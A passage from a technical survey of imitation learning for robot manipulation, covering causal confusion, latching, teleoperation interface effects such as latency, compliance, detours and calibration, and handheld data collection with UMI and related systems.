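The two policies also differ in several ways at once, which prevents a clean comparison of the two kinds of observation. The keypoint policy has a different network, keeps track of which point belongs to which finger, and receives explicit points for the mug. Software placed those points using the mug's true position in the simulator, so the keypoint policy's advantage is an upper bound. These differences apply to all four datasets, so they cannot by themselves explain why some gained more than others.

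Even when policies receive the same information, its form can affect how well they perform. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained policies on an unlimited supply of simulated demonstrations and changed only the scale of the input numbers. The policies' training losses were almost identical, but their success rates differed substantially.

Another confound on the operator's side is that the coloured points brightened when they came within 8 cm of the mug, while the real-looking hand gave no such signal. The novices who saw points may have done better because of that cue, because the hand no longer blocked their view, or both. In a small check on a physical robot, the point-cloud policies trained on the three novice datasets succeeded in 5, 6 and 7 of 10 trials, in the order of the table, but 10 trials each are too few to rank them.

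### Extra information that misleads

A policy can also go wrong because its observation contains too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded actions very well, but the light is an effect of braking.

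Suppose a driver brakes for 20 frames out of every 400, and the light shows whether they were braking in the previous frame. A policy that copies the light is wrong only in the frames where braking starts and stops, so it matches 398 of 400 frames, or 99.5%. A policy that watches for pedestrians might match 98%, so training favours copying the light. When the policy that copies the light drives, the light is off at first, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on. Testing on held-out demonstrations would not reveal the problem, because the human driver controls the light in those recordings too.

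De Haan and colleagues showed the effect by adding the previous action to the observations in two control tasks and three Atari games. In Pong, they printed a symbol for the previous action on the screen, and the policy given the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite driving results by Wang and colleagues, in which policies with access to the car's past path predicted human driving better but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for policies without it.

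*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem when the misleading cue is the previous action. The cue does not have to appear on a dashboard, because two successive images of a moving arm show roughly what the last command was.

One remedy is to remove the misleading cue, such as by cropping out the dashboard, but engineers first have to know which cue it is. De Haan and colleagues trained a single policy to work with many different subsets of its inputs, then ran it in the environment to find the subset that earned the most reward. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, so they fitted a simple model that gives each input its own score. This method found the true causes in the two control tasks after tens of runs. It requires each input to describe one aspect of the scene, which images do not provide. For the Atari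 games, they therefore first trained another network to produce such inputs.

The demonstration interface can also record useful extra information, such as where people look. *GABRIL* (2025) uses gaze recordings to steer a policy's attention away from irrelevant parts of the picture, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their Atari players.

### What a policy can recover from history

Past observations can expose a policy to the copycat problem, but they can also help it infer information it was not given. A robot that does not know how heavy a box is, for instance, can get a clue from its first attempt to lift it. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) studied when a learner can use such clues to eventually match an expert who had the missing information from the start, in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*.

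Their simplest example has five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner sees the expert's pulls and a signal after each pull that says, not always correctly, whether the lever was right. Let $c$ be the correct lever, $a_i$ the lever pulled at step $i$, and $f_i$ the signal. After training on the demonstrations, a behaviour-cloning policy treats its own history as if the expert had produced it:

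$$p_{\text{clone}}(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c)\prod_i \pi_H(a_i \mid c)\,P(f_i \mid a_i, c)$$

This is the right calculation for a recording of the expert, whose choice of lever is evidence about $c$. When the policy chose the lever itself without knowing $c$, its choice is not evidence, and the correct calculation leaves out $\pi_H$:

$$p_{\text{correct}}(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c)\prod_i P(f_i \mid a_i, c)$$

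Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time and the signal 70% of the time. The cloned policy pulls lever 3 at random and gets a negative signal. The probability that lever 3 is correct should fall from 20% to about 10%, but the clone's estimate rises to 79%, because an expert would hardly ever have pulled lever 3 unless it was correct. If the clone pulls the lever again and gets another negative signal, its estimate rises to 98%. Swamy and colleagues call this latching. In one of their settings, the clone was still repeating its first choice after 2,000 steps and was right in one episode in five.

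A less reliable expert can reduce the problem. If the expert had been right only 30% of the time, the same negative signal would have lowered the clone's estimate from 20% to 16%. Operators who always reach with the correct arm, like those in the hidden-block experiment, give the policy no examples of reaching the wrong way, finding nothing and trying the other side.

DAgger avoids latching because its training histories include the learner's own mistakes, along with the expert's corrections. Swamy and colleagues prove that methods of this kind can eventually match the expert's average performance if the history reveals the hidden information and early mistakes are recoverable. In their experiments, simulated runners had to reach a target speed that only the expert knew from the start. Giving the policy the last five steps made behaviour cloning worse but caused no sharp decline with DAgger.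 Their proof covers hidden information that stays fixed during an episode, and *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) extends the theory to information that changes.

Newer robotics results differ on how serious the problem with history is. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested policies on four real tasks that require memory, such as searching drawers for a key. Policies given only the current observation succeeded 14.4% of the time on average, and adding regularly sampled past observations lowered this to 12.8%. Success rose to 53.6% when a vision-language model picked out a few important moments, such as a drawer opening, and the policy received only those frames and the current one.

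Their explanation is that demonstrations cover a tiny share of possible histories. A robot that misses a grasp twice has a history unlike any in the data, even if the task is in a familiar state. Keeping only the important moments makes that history look like one from the demonstrations. Predicting longer action chunks also helped. On a mug-swapping task, ordinary history worked just as well once there were enough demonstrations.

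Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, are more optimistic about using ordinary history. They trained nearly 200 policies and found that long histories worked on many tasks with enough data and a suitable network. When long-history policies failed, it was usually because they handled the object poorly and seldom because they forgot where it had to go. On a task that required exactly two scoops of marshmallows, a policy with 92 past observations did well after only 100 demonstrations. Sobol Mark and colleagues had reported 25% for ordinary history on a similar task, though with a different robot.

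More data may not always be enough. Park and Levine generated fresh demonstrations throughout training, using scripts designed to imitate human movement, and adding history to the policy's input still lowered the success rate. They leave open whether the policy was copying its previous action or had more ways to encounter an unfamiliar input. The policies with history also had lower prediction errors, so an engineer choosing by that measure would have picked the less successful ones.

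## Pauses, detours and calibration in a large robot data operation

The hidden-block experiment is part of *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, a November 2026 study by Maniformer. Hu (2026), in *AgiBot Unit Maniformer Debuts Data Platform to Address Embodied AI Training Bottleneck*, reports that the Shanghai robot maker AgiBot launched Maniformer in April 2026 to provide robot data and the equipment for collecting it. Maniformer therefore has a commercial interest in the claim that collection equipment matters.

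The study's records cover 207,030 hours of collection in 20,253 task entries, but its experiments are much smaller. Most compare 30 trials per condition on a few tasks, with a limited set of operators. The experiments on trained policies use one pretrained model, $\pi_{0.5}$, and some rely on a single training run. The study tested operators and policies in separate experiments. To connect the two, the team plans future work that would collect data with different control set-ups and train a policy on each. Other groups have tested some of the links between them.

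### One controller for the whole body

A mobile robot with two arms also has a base, a waist, a head and two grippers to move. An operator who controls all of these parts through the same hand controllers has to switch modes and move the parts in turn. The team compared this with two ways of sharing the work. In the first, software bends the waist to suit the positions of the hands and head. In the second, the operator's headset also drives the base and the head. Operators either picked an item off the floor and placed it on a table behind the robot, or wiped two separate patches of a table. The results table gives median times over 30 attempts.

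| What the hand controllers drive | Floor pick | Wiping |
|---|---|---|
| Every body part | 35.7 s | 27.0 s |
| Everything except the waist | 26.7 s | 19.3 s |
| Arms and grippers only | 16.7 s | 15.3 s |

Suppose driving to the table takes 8 seconds, straightening up takes 5 and moving the arm takes 6, with a second for each switch. The three movements take 21 seconds in turn but as little as 8 together, though the arm usually has to wait for the base before it can put anything down. Operators also have to learn to overlap their movements, and in the company's logs, novices move one part at a time even when they don't have to.

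When an operator controls a robot's arms in turn, the recording contains many stretches in which an arm waits even though the task doesn't require it. Zhao, Ba and Zhi (2026), in *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies*, tested whether a policy trained on such recordings learns to wait too. Their robot has three arms, but one operator can drive only two at a time, so the third holds still until the operator switches to it. Software cut the recordings into segments, and a scheduler rearranged them so that the task would finish as early as possible. For example, one arm can pick up a roll of tape while the other two open a bag, but the tape can't go in until the bag is open. A vision-language model proposed these ordering rules, and one of the researchers checked them.

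On all six real tasks, the policy trained on the retimed recordings finished faster on average than the policy trained on the originals, counting only successful trials. The two policies succeeded about equally often. Since both learned from the same arm movements, this is fairly direct evidence that a limit of the interface can slow down the trained robot.

Parallel control removes the waiting, but a policy can still learn the operator's timing as if the task required it. In *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations in which two arms began independent jobs at the same moment. When they held one arm still for 4 seconds, the other finished 2.56 seconds late. Training on the same demonstrations retimed in many ways cut the delay to 0.25 seconds. On a real letter-sorting task, policies trained on one or two fixed schedules succeeded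 in 90 to 92% of trials from the usual start, but in only 0 to 36% from the worst of six starts, which differed in how far each arm had got. With varied timing, the success rate from the worst start was 76%.

Some interfaces don't capture the operator's whole body. *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared three interfaces for the same humanoid robot, with 40 demonstrations per task and a separate policy trained for each interface. Only the motion-capture interface, which copied the operator's whole body joint by joint, allowed demonstrations of pressing a bin's pedal with the foot. The second interface gave the legs only a speed and a height to follow, and its policy took 42 footsteps to place a drinks can, compared with 12 for the motion-capture policy. But the second interface's policy did no worse at moving a cup on a shelf (93% progress against 80%, in five trials each). Controlling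 the extra joints clearly matters when the task uses them, but five trials are too few to show much about other tasks.

### Soft arms and stiff arms

Contact tasks go wrong for a different reason, which is that a stiff position controller keeps pushing toward its exact target even when a hinge or a table blocks it. Suppose a door handle is 80 cm from the hinge and the operator pulls it 20 cm in a straight line. The handle can move only along an arc, so the target ends up about 2.5 cm outside it. A controller that pulls with 50 newtons per centimetre of error then pulls against the hinge with 123 newtons. A more flexible controller, set to 10 newtons per centimetre, pulls with about 25.

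Compliant control, which the study also calls force control, lets the arm give way like this. In the Maniformer study, experienced operators did each of four tasks 30 times with each kind of control.

| Task | Success, stiff | Success, compliant | Peak force, stiff | Peak force, compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 11.2 N | 12.1 N |
| Opening a door | 83.3% | 100% | 120.5 N | 34.6 N |
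| Wiping a whiteboard | 80.0% | 100% | 94.4 N | 29.2 N |
| Carrying a box with both hands | 86.7% | 100% | 72.6 and 85.3 N | 32.7 and 25.7 N |

Stiff control failed in 15 of the 90 trials that involved sustained contact, and compliant control failed in none, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The force figures are weaker evidence because they come from representative runs rather than averages. By the team's count, 18.5% of its recorded hours were spent on tasks that clearly need compliance, and another 38.7% on tasks that would benefit from it.

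Nobody trained a policy on either set of recordings. A stiff arm makes the operator readjust the target repeatedly, and the file includes those readjustments. With a soft arm, the commanded and measured positions are further apart. In the door example, pressing with 10 newtons requires a gap of 2 mm for the stiff arm and 1 cm for the soft one. A file that contains only measured positions omits that gap.

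### Where the delay comes from

To correct a mistake, an operator has to see it first. In the study's model, the total delay between a command and the picture of its result is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{send}} + \ell_{\text{process}} + \ell_{\text{video}} + \max_{i \in R} \ell_i$$

Here $\ell_{\text{send}}$ is the time to transmit the command, $\ell_{\text{process}}$ is the time to process it, $\ell_{\text{video}}$ is the delay of the camera picture, and $\ell_i$ is the time body part $i$ takes to respond. $R$ is the set of body parts the task needs. They respond in parallel, so only the slowest one counts.

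If transmission takes 10 ms, processing 60 ms and video 90 ms, and the arm responds in 80 ms and the gripper in 150 ms, the total delay is 310 ms, because only the slower of the two responses counts. A faster arm would not change the total, but a gripper as fast as the arm would reduce it to 240 ms. The team found that grippers, waists and bases were the most common bottlenecks. Each extra 100 ms of gripper delay added about 200 ms to a pick-and-place, because the gripper closes once and opens once.

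Processing delay depends little on how fast the computer calculates. Some of the team's smoothing filters ran in under a hundredth of a millisecond but made the motion lag by more than 200 ms at certain frequencies. For instance, a filter that averages the last 13 readings lags the hand by six readings, which is 200 ms at 30 readings per second.

The team measured how delay affected operators' speed in simulation by adding it to the controls and timing how long operators took to bring the gripper to a target pose. For a 2 cm target, the mean time rose from about 13 seconds with no added delay to 26 seconds with 200 ms and 62 seconds with 800 ms. There were ten trials per condition, and the system's own delay was about 33 ms. Delay slows operators because they overshoot, wait for the picture to catch up and then reverse. With a 200 ms delay, a gripper moving at 10 cm per second is 2 cm further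 on than the picture shows, which is enough to carry it across a 2 cm target, though it could still be inside an 8 cm one. Reducing the delay below about 100 ms brought little benefit.

The formula does not include the person's reaction time, which adds further delay. A system delay of around 200 ms is about as long as a typical human reaction, so it roughly doubles the time before a correction arrives, as *ExtremControl* points out.

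Delay can also damage the trained policy. In Hu and colleagues' *OpenHLM* experiments, the humanoid's low-level controller looked ahead at the motion it was about to perform, so it ran behind the operator. They recorded 40 demonstrations of the drinks-can task at each of four delays and trained a policy on each set. Policies were scored on the stages they completed over five trials. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, demonstrations took about 35 seconds and the policy scored 10 of 15 points (67%). With 0.6 seconds, demonstrations took 41 seconds and the policy scored 2 of 15 (13%). Some delay was still better than none, because without look-ahead the robot stuttered and stamped as it walked. The same look-ahead setting also affected the robot during testing, so the fall to 13% may come partly from the delay the policy itself had to work with, as well as from worse demonstrations.

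### How much of a detour a policy keeps

Small workspaces, awkward controls and delays make operators pause, take detours and correct themselves. The Maniformer team tested the effect of including such movements in training data. Its robot picked up and placed a block with the right arm, then did the same with the left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0, 20, 50 or 80% contained pauses and detours. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer on average than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. They averaged 1.6 pauses of more than 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 in the clean ones.

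| Share of demonstrations with detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in the data (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of the policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in the data (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of the policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Mismatch between action chunks | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Policy's time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

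The share of the defect that a policy keeps is its own increase divided by the increase in the data:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{m^{\text{policy}}_{80\%} - m^{\text{policy}}_{0\%}}{m^{\text{data}}_{80\%} - m^{\text{data}}_{0\%}}$$

where $m$ is the path length or the jerk. Before rounding, the path grew by 0.215 m in the data and 0.194 m in the policy, so the policy kept $0.194/0.215$, or about 90%, of the extra distance. For jerk, the increases were 2.17 and 0.98, which gives 45%.

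These percentages describe only the increase, and even the policy trained on clean data took a path 13% longer than its demonstrations. How much the policy retained also depended on the share of bad data. When 20% of the data was bad, the policy picked up about 60% of the extra path length and less than 10% of the extra jerk, based on rounded figures.

A plausible reason for the difference is that jolts occur at different moments in different recordings, so a model fitted to all the recordings smooths many of them away. It reproduces a detour if enough recordings take the same one. Smoothing the recorded motion during data cleaning would leave most of the extra distance in place.

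The mismatch in the table concerns the joins between action chunks. When the policy makes a new prediction, the arm is already moving at the velocity the old chunk gave it. The measure compares the two velocities:

$$\frac{|v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}}|}{|v_{\text{old}}|}$$

If the old chunk had the arm moving at 10 cm per second and the new one starts in the same direction at 6.4, the mismatch is 0.36. If the new one starts at 2.2, it is 0.78. When only a fifth of the demonstrations were bad, the mismatch had already reached 0.58, but the policy's jerk had hardly changed. The team conjectures, but did not test, that successive predictions are more likely to disagree because pauses and corrections pair nearly the same situation with different actions. Li and colleagues' action variance measures this inconsistency in the data.

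Execution time rose by 7.3 seconds, or 29%. The wrist's average speed while moving changed little, so the longer path accounts for at most about 5 of those seconds, and the rest is time spent waiting.

The experiment uses detours as a proxy for the effects of an interface. It shows roughly how detours in the data affect one policy on one task. It doesn't show how many detours a given interface defect causes, because the team did not produce one set of detours with a slow video link and another with an awkward controller.

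### Pauses before difficult moves

Pauses carried over from demonstrations to policies less predictably than path length did. The number of periods when the robot was nearly still did not rise steadily with the share of bad demonstrations. But in other experiments, pauses caused failures. Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* that policies trained on unfiltered demonstrations often stopped where the demonstrators had hesitated, and sometimes never moved again.

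Suppose an operator stops for nine steps above a glass and then reaches for it. The recording contains ten frames that look practically alike, nine with the action "stay" and one with the action "reach". A policy that outputs the most common action, one step at a time, never leaves, because staying produces the same picture again. A policy that samples from the recorded actions leaves after ten steps on average, but about 4% of the time it is still there after 30. Predicting chunks of actions longer than the pause helps, because a chunk that starts during the pause then includes the reach.

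Engineers can cut the pauses out afterwards. *MoMaGen* (2025) describes operators who hesitated before grasping because depth was hard to judge in a simulated scene. Its software deletes any stretch in which no joint reading changes by more than 0.001 over five steps. Chen and colleagues warn that such filters need careful tuning and can reduce precision, because people pause and make small movements where a task is delicate. They kept the pauses and used them as a signal. When a policy stalled, their software moved the arms slightly back towards the starting position and let the policy continue. This raised success by 5 to 10 points on simulated two-armed tasks. It raised success by 15 to 35 points on a real connector-insertion task, but that policy had learned from a simulated expert, so a human operator's pauses can't explain its stalling.

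Some detours are also worth keeping. Leaning over to look for the hidden block lengthened the path, so a filter on path length would have removed the movement that let the policy determine which arm to use.

### Joints that report the wrong angle

A recording can be misleading even if the operator moved perfectly. Each joint of a robot measures its angle from a zero position that technicians set, and two robots of the same model may disagree about where zero is. If robot $i$ has an error $b_i$ in a joint, it records

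$$q_i^{\text{obs}} = q^{\text{true}} + b_i$$

Suppose one robot's joint sensor is accurate and another's reads 4 degrees too high. Both robots start in the same pose and turn the joint by 5 degrees, so the first records a move from 30 to 35 degrees and the second from 34 to 39. Absolute commands would give the policy two different targets, 35 and 39, for the same camera image. The relative command is $+5$ for both robots because the error cancels in the subtraction, but the second robot's joint reading is still wrong in the observation.

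The Maniformer team used relative joint commands and tested how much that remaining error matters. They took good recordings of a task in which one arm hands a test tube to the other, which inserts it in a rack, and added fixed errors to the joint readings in some of them. Each training set had 100 recordings, and the team tested each policy in 30 trials on an accurately calibrated robot.

| Training set | Success |
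|---|---|
| 100 accurate | 63.3% |
| 25 accurate, 75 with errors | 66.7% |
| None accurate, errors averaging zero | 20.0% |
| None accurate, errors not averaging zero | 26.7% |

Replacing three-quarters of the accurate recordings did no visible harm, but replacing the last quarter as well lowered performance by 40 points (95% confidence interval about 15 to 59). It did not help that the errors cancelled out on average, because the policy is trained on individual recordings, and every recording in the fully replaced set paired the pictures with joint readings that the test robot would not produce.

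The team suggests that the conflicting readings taught the policy to rely more on the cameras. That fits the second row, but if it were the whole explanation, the last two rows should also show good results, since their readings conflicted too. The accurate quarter seems to have taught the policy which movements matched the test robot's readings.

In a separate test, the error was on the robot that ran the policy, and all 30 trials failed, though the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. The test does not show how small an error would have been harmless. The team recommends checking every robot's joint readings against a standard pose before it runs a policy, and keeping some recordings that match that robot in any mixed dataset.

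Leaving the joint readings out of the observation would remove the error completely. In Hu and colleagues' *OpenHLM* experiments, leaving them out made little difference on its own, as did switching from absolute to relative commands. With both changes together, the humanoid drifted into unfamiliar poses and failed badly. With only increments and no readings, a policy has to judge the robot's posture from the cameras, which did not see its legs well.

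### Buttons for motions the operator cannot make

Cleaning and recalibration repair existing data. Another approach is to change the interface so that the operator no longer has to struggle. In *Hybrid Imitation Learning*, van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues (2025) gave operators commands for tasks that are hard for a human hand but easy for a robot, such as holding an exact angle, returning to the same viewpoint or turning a wrist through several full revolutions. The operator triggers a command with a button, a menu or a spoken word, and the software takes over until the motion is finished.

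The file records the button press as well as the motion. Each action is $[x_t, p_t]$, where $x_t$ is the ordinary movement command and $p_t$ has one entry per button, set to $+1$ around the start of that button's motion and $-1$ otherwise. The policy learns to predict both, so at test time it can press the buttons itself.

To measure the effect, Van Haastregt and colleagues replayed existing human demonstrations in simulation and inserted the automatic motion where an operator would have used it. In one task, the robot threads a square nut onto a peg using only a wrist camera, and the button moves the gripper to a fixed spot above the peg. In the other, the robot puts a mug in a drawer. The first button stores the drawer's position, and the second moves the mug there. Each success rate comes from 1,500 trials.

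| Training data | Nut on peg | Mug in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 37.2% | 20.3% |
| With automatic motions, policy has no buttons | 29.7% | 24.3% |
| With automatic motions, policy has buttons | 53.1% | 32.3% |

The middle row separates the effect of the data from the effect of the buttons. For the mug, about a third of the 12-point gain came from cleaner motion in the recordings. For the nut, the automatic motion made the recordings worse to learn from. That motion depends on the gripper's exact position, which the policy was not given, so a policy without the button had to imitate the motion from the picture alone. An aid that helps the operator can therefore hurt the policy if the policy doesn't have it too.

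On a real robot, the policy with buttons unscrewed a cap in 14 of 21 trials, and the one without in 8. Two equally good policies would differ by that much about one time in eight. In its failed trials, the policy without buttons turned the cap once or twice and then tried to lift it, because a closed cap and a half-opened one look almost the same. The automatic motion turns the cap a set number of times, whatever the cap looks like. On two other tasks, the results were nearly equal. Both policies had learned from demonstrations made with the buttons, so these trials do not measure how the buttons affected the operators, and nobody measured the operators' workload.

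The motions also have to be written by hand for each task, and a policy can trigger one at the wrong time. In simulation, this happened in 20% of the nut trials and 7% of the mug trials. In most of those mug trials, the policy tried to carry a mug the gripper had not picked up, and none of these attempts succeeded.

### Feedback after each recording

A cheaper remedy is to keep the same controls and tell operators what was wrong with their last attempt. Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a humanoid at Siemens, described in *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*. Software measures jerk, stalling, commands close to their limits and how often the gripper opens and shuts. A vision-language model tracks the task's progress on video, and a language model turns the findings into advice, such as gripping an object at its edge to leave room for the other hand.

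On 100 recordings, the system caught 24 of the 28 failures an expert had identified, and it wrongly rejected two successes. It took 43 seconds to respond after an attempt of about 50 seconds, or 20 seconds if it started analyzing during the attempt. The human expert needed 15 seconds.

Three novices then tried the system, with 30 attempts per task. On a task in which one arm hands an object to the other, the operator with feedback succeeded 87% of the time, and the two without it 67% and 53%. Because only one person received feedback on this task, the gap may be due to individual differences. One operator succeeded 93% of the time on a task with feedback and 67% on a task without it, but the tasks were different. The measure also favours the system, because an attempt counted as a success if it had no more than three errors of the kind the system coaches people to avoid. Narayanan and colleagues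 call the study exploratory, and they did not train a policy on the recordings.

Feedback suits defects that come from inexperience, because it can improve how people use a device but can't make a wrist turn through three revolutions. The system's quality score counts jerk but not path length, although the progress tracking can catch an arm that wanders. Yet in the detour experiment, the policy smoothed out more than half of the extra jerk and kept nearly all of the extra distance.

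## A handheld gripper that needs no robot

Slow joints, delayed video and awkward controls affect a recording only because the person has to operate a robot to make it. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced UMI, a handheld gripper that lets a person record a task without a robot. A policy trained on the recordings later controls a robot arm with a matching gripper.

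### The device

The UMI gripper is a 3D-printed tool with a trigger and two soft fingers that open to 8 cm. It weighs 780 grams, and its only sensor is a GoPro camera. The printed parts cost $73, and the camera and accessories cost $298. A robot trained on the demonstrations has the same fingers and a camera in the same position, so its images look almost identical to the recorded ones.

A camera this close to the fingers misses much of the scene, so Chi and colleagues added a fisheye lens with a 155-degree view and two side mirrors. The mirrors show the object from other angles, which gives some information about depth. In their test task, the robot had to turn an espresso cup and put it on a saucer with the handle pointing left. The policy succeeded in 20 of 20 trials with the full picture and in 11 with the picture cropped to 69 degrees. The evidence for the mirrors is weaker. The policy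 succeeded 18 times without them, 17 times with the raw mirror images and 20 times after software flipped those images the right way round.

### Recovering position from video

A handheld gripper has no robot arm, so its pose cannot be calculated from joint angles. UMI instead uses SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which tracks points in the scene from frame to frame to work out where they are and how the camera moved. The demonstrator first films the scene for about a minute to build a map, and the software then locates every demonstration on that map.

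With video alone, a short movement past nearby objects can look the same as a long movement past distant ones. The GoPro's motion sensors distinguish the two and allow tracking to continue when the picture briefly blurs. Markers on the fingers show how far the gripper is open. The average tracking error, measured against a motion-capture system, was 6.1 mm in position and 3.5 degrees in rotation. The method needs visible texture, so it works poorly in a room with plain white walls.

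The map's coordinates have nothing to do with the robot's. Chi and colleagues therefore use relative commands, measured from the start of each action chunk. If $T_0$ is the gripper's pose at that point and $T_t$ a later one, the action is $T_0^{-1}T_t$. Changing the map's coordinates multiplies every pose by the same transformation $G$, which cancels:

$$(G\,T_0)^{-1}(G\,T_t) = T_0^{-1}T_t$$

Absolute commands depend on the calibration between map and robot. If it is off by 2 degrees, a target 60 cm from the robot's base ends up 2 cm to one side. On the cup task, relative commands succeeded in 20 of 20 trials, step-by-step increments in 16 and absolute commands in 5. Chi and colleagues attribute the last result to calibration, so it is weak evidence about absolute commands in data that a robot records from its own joints.

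Two-handed tasks also need the pose of one gripper relative to the other, which the shared map provides. Without this relative pose, success at folding a sweater fell from 14 of 20 trials to 6, often because the grippers no longer grasped the hem together.

### Latency matching

The GoPro stores pictures and motion readings in one synchronised file, and the distance between the gripper's fingers is measured from the same pictures, so the recording contains no machine delay. The robot does have delays, so a policy trained on these recordings will receive mismatched inputs and act late unless latency matching corrects for the delays when the policy runs.

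1. *Measure the delays.* To time the camera, Chi and colleagues point it at a monitor showing a QR code of the current time. The camera's delay is the time at which the picture arrives, minus the time in the code, minus the monitor's own delay. To time the gripper, they command a smooth back-and-forth motion and find the time shift that best aligns the commanded and reported positions. They then subtract the time the report took to arrive. They time the arm the same way, but a person steers it for safety.
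2. *Align the observations.* The camera is usually the slowest source. For each picture, the software works out where the arm and gripper were when the camera took it, and gives the policy those values.
3. *Drop outdated actions.* The policy predicts a series of poses with times attached, starting from the moment of the picture. The software discards the ones that the robot can no longer reach on time.
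4. *Send the rest early.* Each command goes out ahead of time by the delay of the device that has to carry it out.

Suppose the camera takes 120 ms, the policy 80 ms, the arm 100 ms and the gripper 150 ms, with one action every 50 ms. The arm cannot respond to a picture until 300 ms after the camera took it, so the software drops the arm's first six actions, which were due at 0 to 250 ms. If the robot has to release an object at 400 ms, the software sends the gripper command at 250 ms and the matching arm command at 300 ms.

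Chi and colleagues tested this on a robot that threw objects into bins beyond its reach. With latency matching, 105 of 120 objects landed in the correct bin (87.5%). When they ran the same policy but treated all the measured delays as zero, 69 did (57.5%). The arm moved jerkily and the gripper released at the wrong moment, although grasping was barely affected. Both conditions used the same training data, so the drop came entirely from how the policy ran.

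The latency correction is probably incomplete. On the slower tasks, the robot ran at half the demonstrators' speed because it moved more smoothly that way, which Chi and colleagues suspect was due to imperfect latency matching. The correction also leaves the person's reaction time in the data.

### What the gripper removes

Chi and colleagues counted how many demonstrations a person could record in 15 minutes, including time spent resetting objects and dealing with robot faults. On the cup task, UMI was more than three times as fast as a SpaceMouse and about half as fast as a bare hand. On the throwing task, it was 64% as fast as the bare hand, while the SpaceMouse produced no successful demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues found the same limit with their pan task.

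These are effects on the demonstrator, who no longer has to deal with control lag or convert hand movements into knob movements. Chi and colleagues did not train a policy on the SpaceMouse data.

The device also restores some of the sense of touch, though a trigger dulls it. *FOMI* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaced UMI's trigger and gears with rigid scissor handles, which transmit about half to two-thirds of the force at the gripper's fingertips to the user's hand. Three people without robot experience tried both devices on four delicate tasks, such as moving potato chips without breaking them. They succeeded in 86.6% of attempts with the scissor handles and 64.6% with UMI. The training data included no force readings.

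Portability matters more for the policy. Three people recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 30 homes, offices, restaurants and outdoor places, in 12 person-hours. A policy trained on these demonstrations succeeded in 43 of 60 trials (72%) at a café table and a water fountain that were not in its training data. A policy trained only on the laboratory recordings failed all 20 trials and did not move towards the cup. The laboratory set had only 305 demonstrations, so the variety of places may not explain the whole difference.

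### What it adds

A person can make movements that the robot cannot. When Chi and colleagues ran the cup policy on a second type of arm, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials and failed twice because joints reached their limits. If the researchers know where the robot's base will stand, they can filter out demonstrations that the arm could not follow, but the demonstrator gets no warning while recording them.

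The demonstrator also sees the whole room, while the policy receives only the wrist camera's images. A fisheye lens narrows this observation gap, which also appeared in the hidden-block experiment, but doesn't close it.

Finally, the recording shows where a hand moved the gripper, but not how a particular arm lags or stops short when it presses on something. It also contains few of the mistakes that a policy makes, and so few examples of recovering from them. Demonstrators can add recoveries deliberately. For a dish-washing task, Chi and colleagues recorded people resuming the wash after someone had put more ketchup on the plate.

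### Corrections without running the robot

Researchers usually collect recoveries by running the policy on a robot and having a person take over when it fails. *HIL-UMI* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead runs the policy alongside a handheld demonstration. The policy receives the same pictures and predicts its next action, but no robot carries it out. Where the prediction differs from what the person does, the policy probably needs more data.

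The software draws $N = 10$ predicted action chunks $A^{(1)}, \ldots, A^{(N)}$ and compares them with the person's own movement $H$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\rho\big(A^{(n)},H\big) - \frac{1}{2N(N-1)}\sum_{n\ne m}\rho\big(A^{(n)},A^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a distance that combines position, rotation and gripper opening. The first term is the average distance from the predictions to the person's movement. The second is half the average distance between the predictions, so a policy does not score worse merely because it predicts several ways to do something.

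Suppose the person moves 10 cm to the right. If all ten predictions are 10 cm to the left, the score is 20. If five are to the left and five to the right, the average distance to the person is 10, and subtracting half the average distance between predictions, about 5.6, gives a score of 4.4. When the score passes a threshold, the person records a new demonstration from that point to the end of the current step of the task.

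Han and colleagues also train a second model to estimate how much the task progresses between two pictures. If it predicts little progress while the person is clearly advancing the task, the person records extra data for that model too. The researchers use its estimates to label the best 30% of the original demonstrations as good, and they label all the new policy data as good. The policy trains on all the data with these labels, and at test time the software sets the label to "good".

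On four tasks, this improved the policy more than the same number of ordinary handheld frames. In cube stacking, the average progress score rose from 84 to 100 over three rounds. Each score comes from only ten trials, and with other thresholds the scores sometimes fell before they rose, so the smaller differences mean little.

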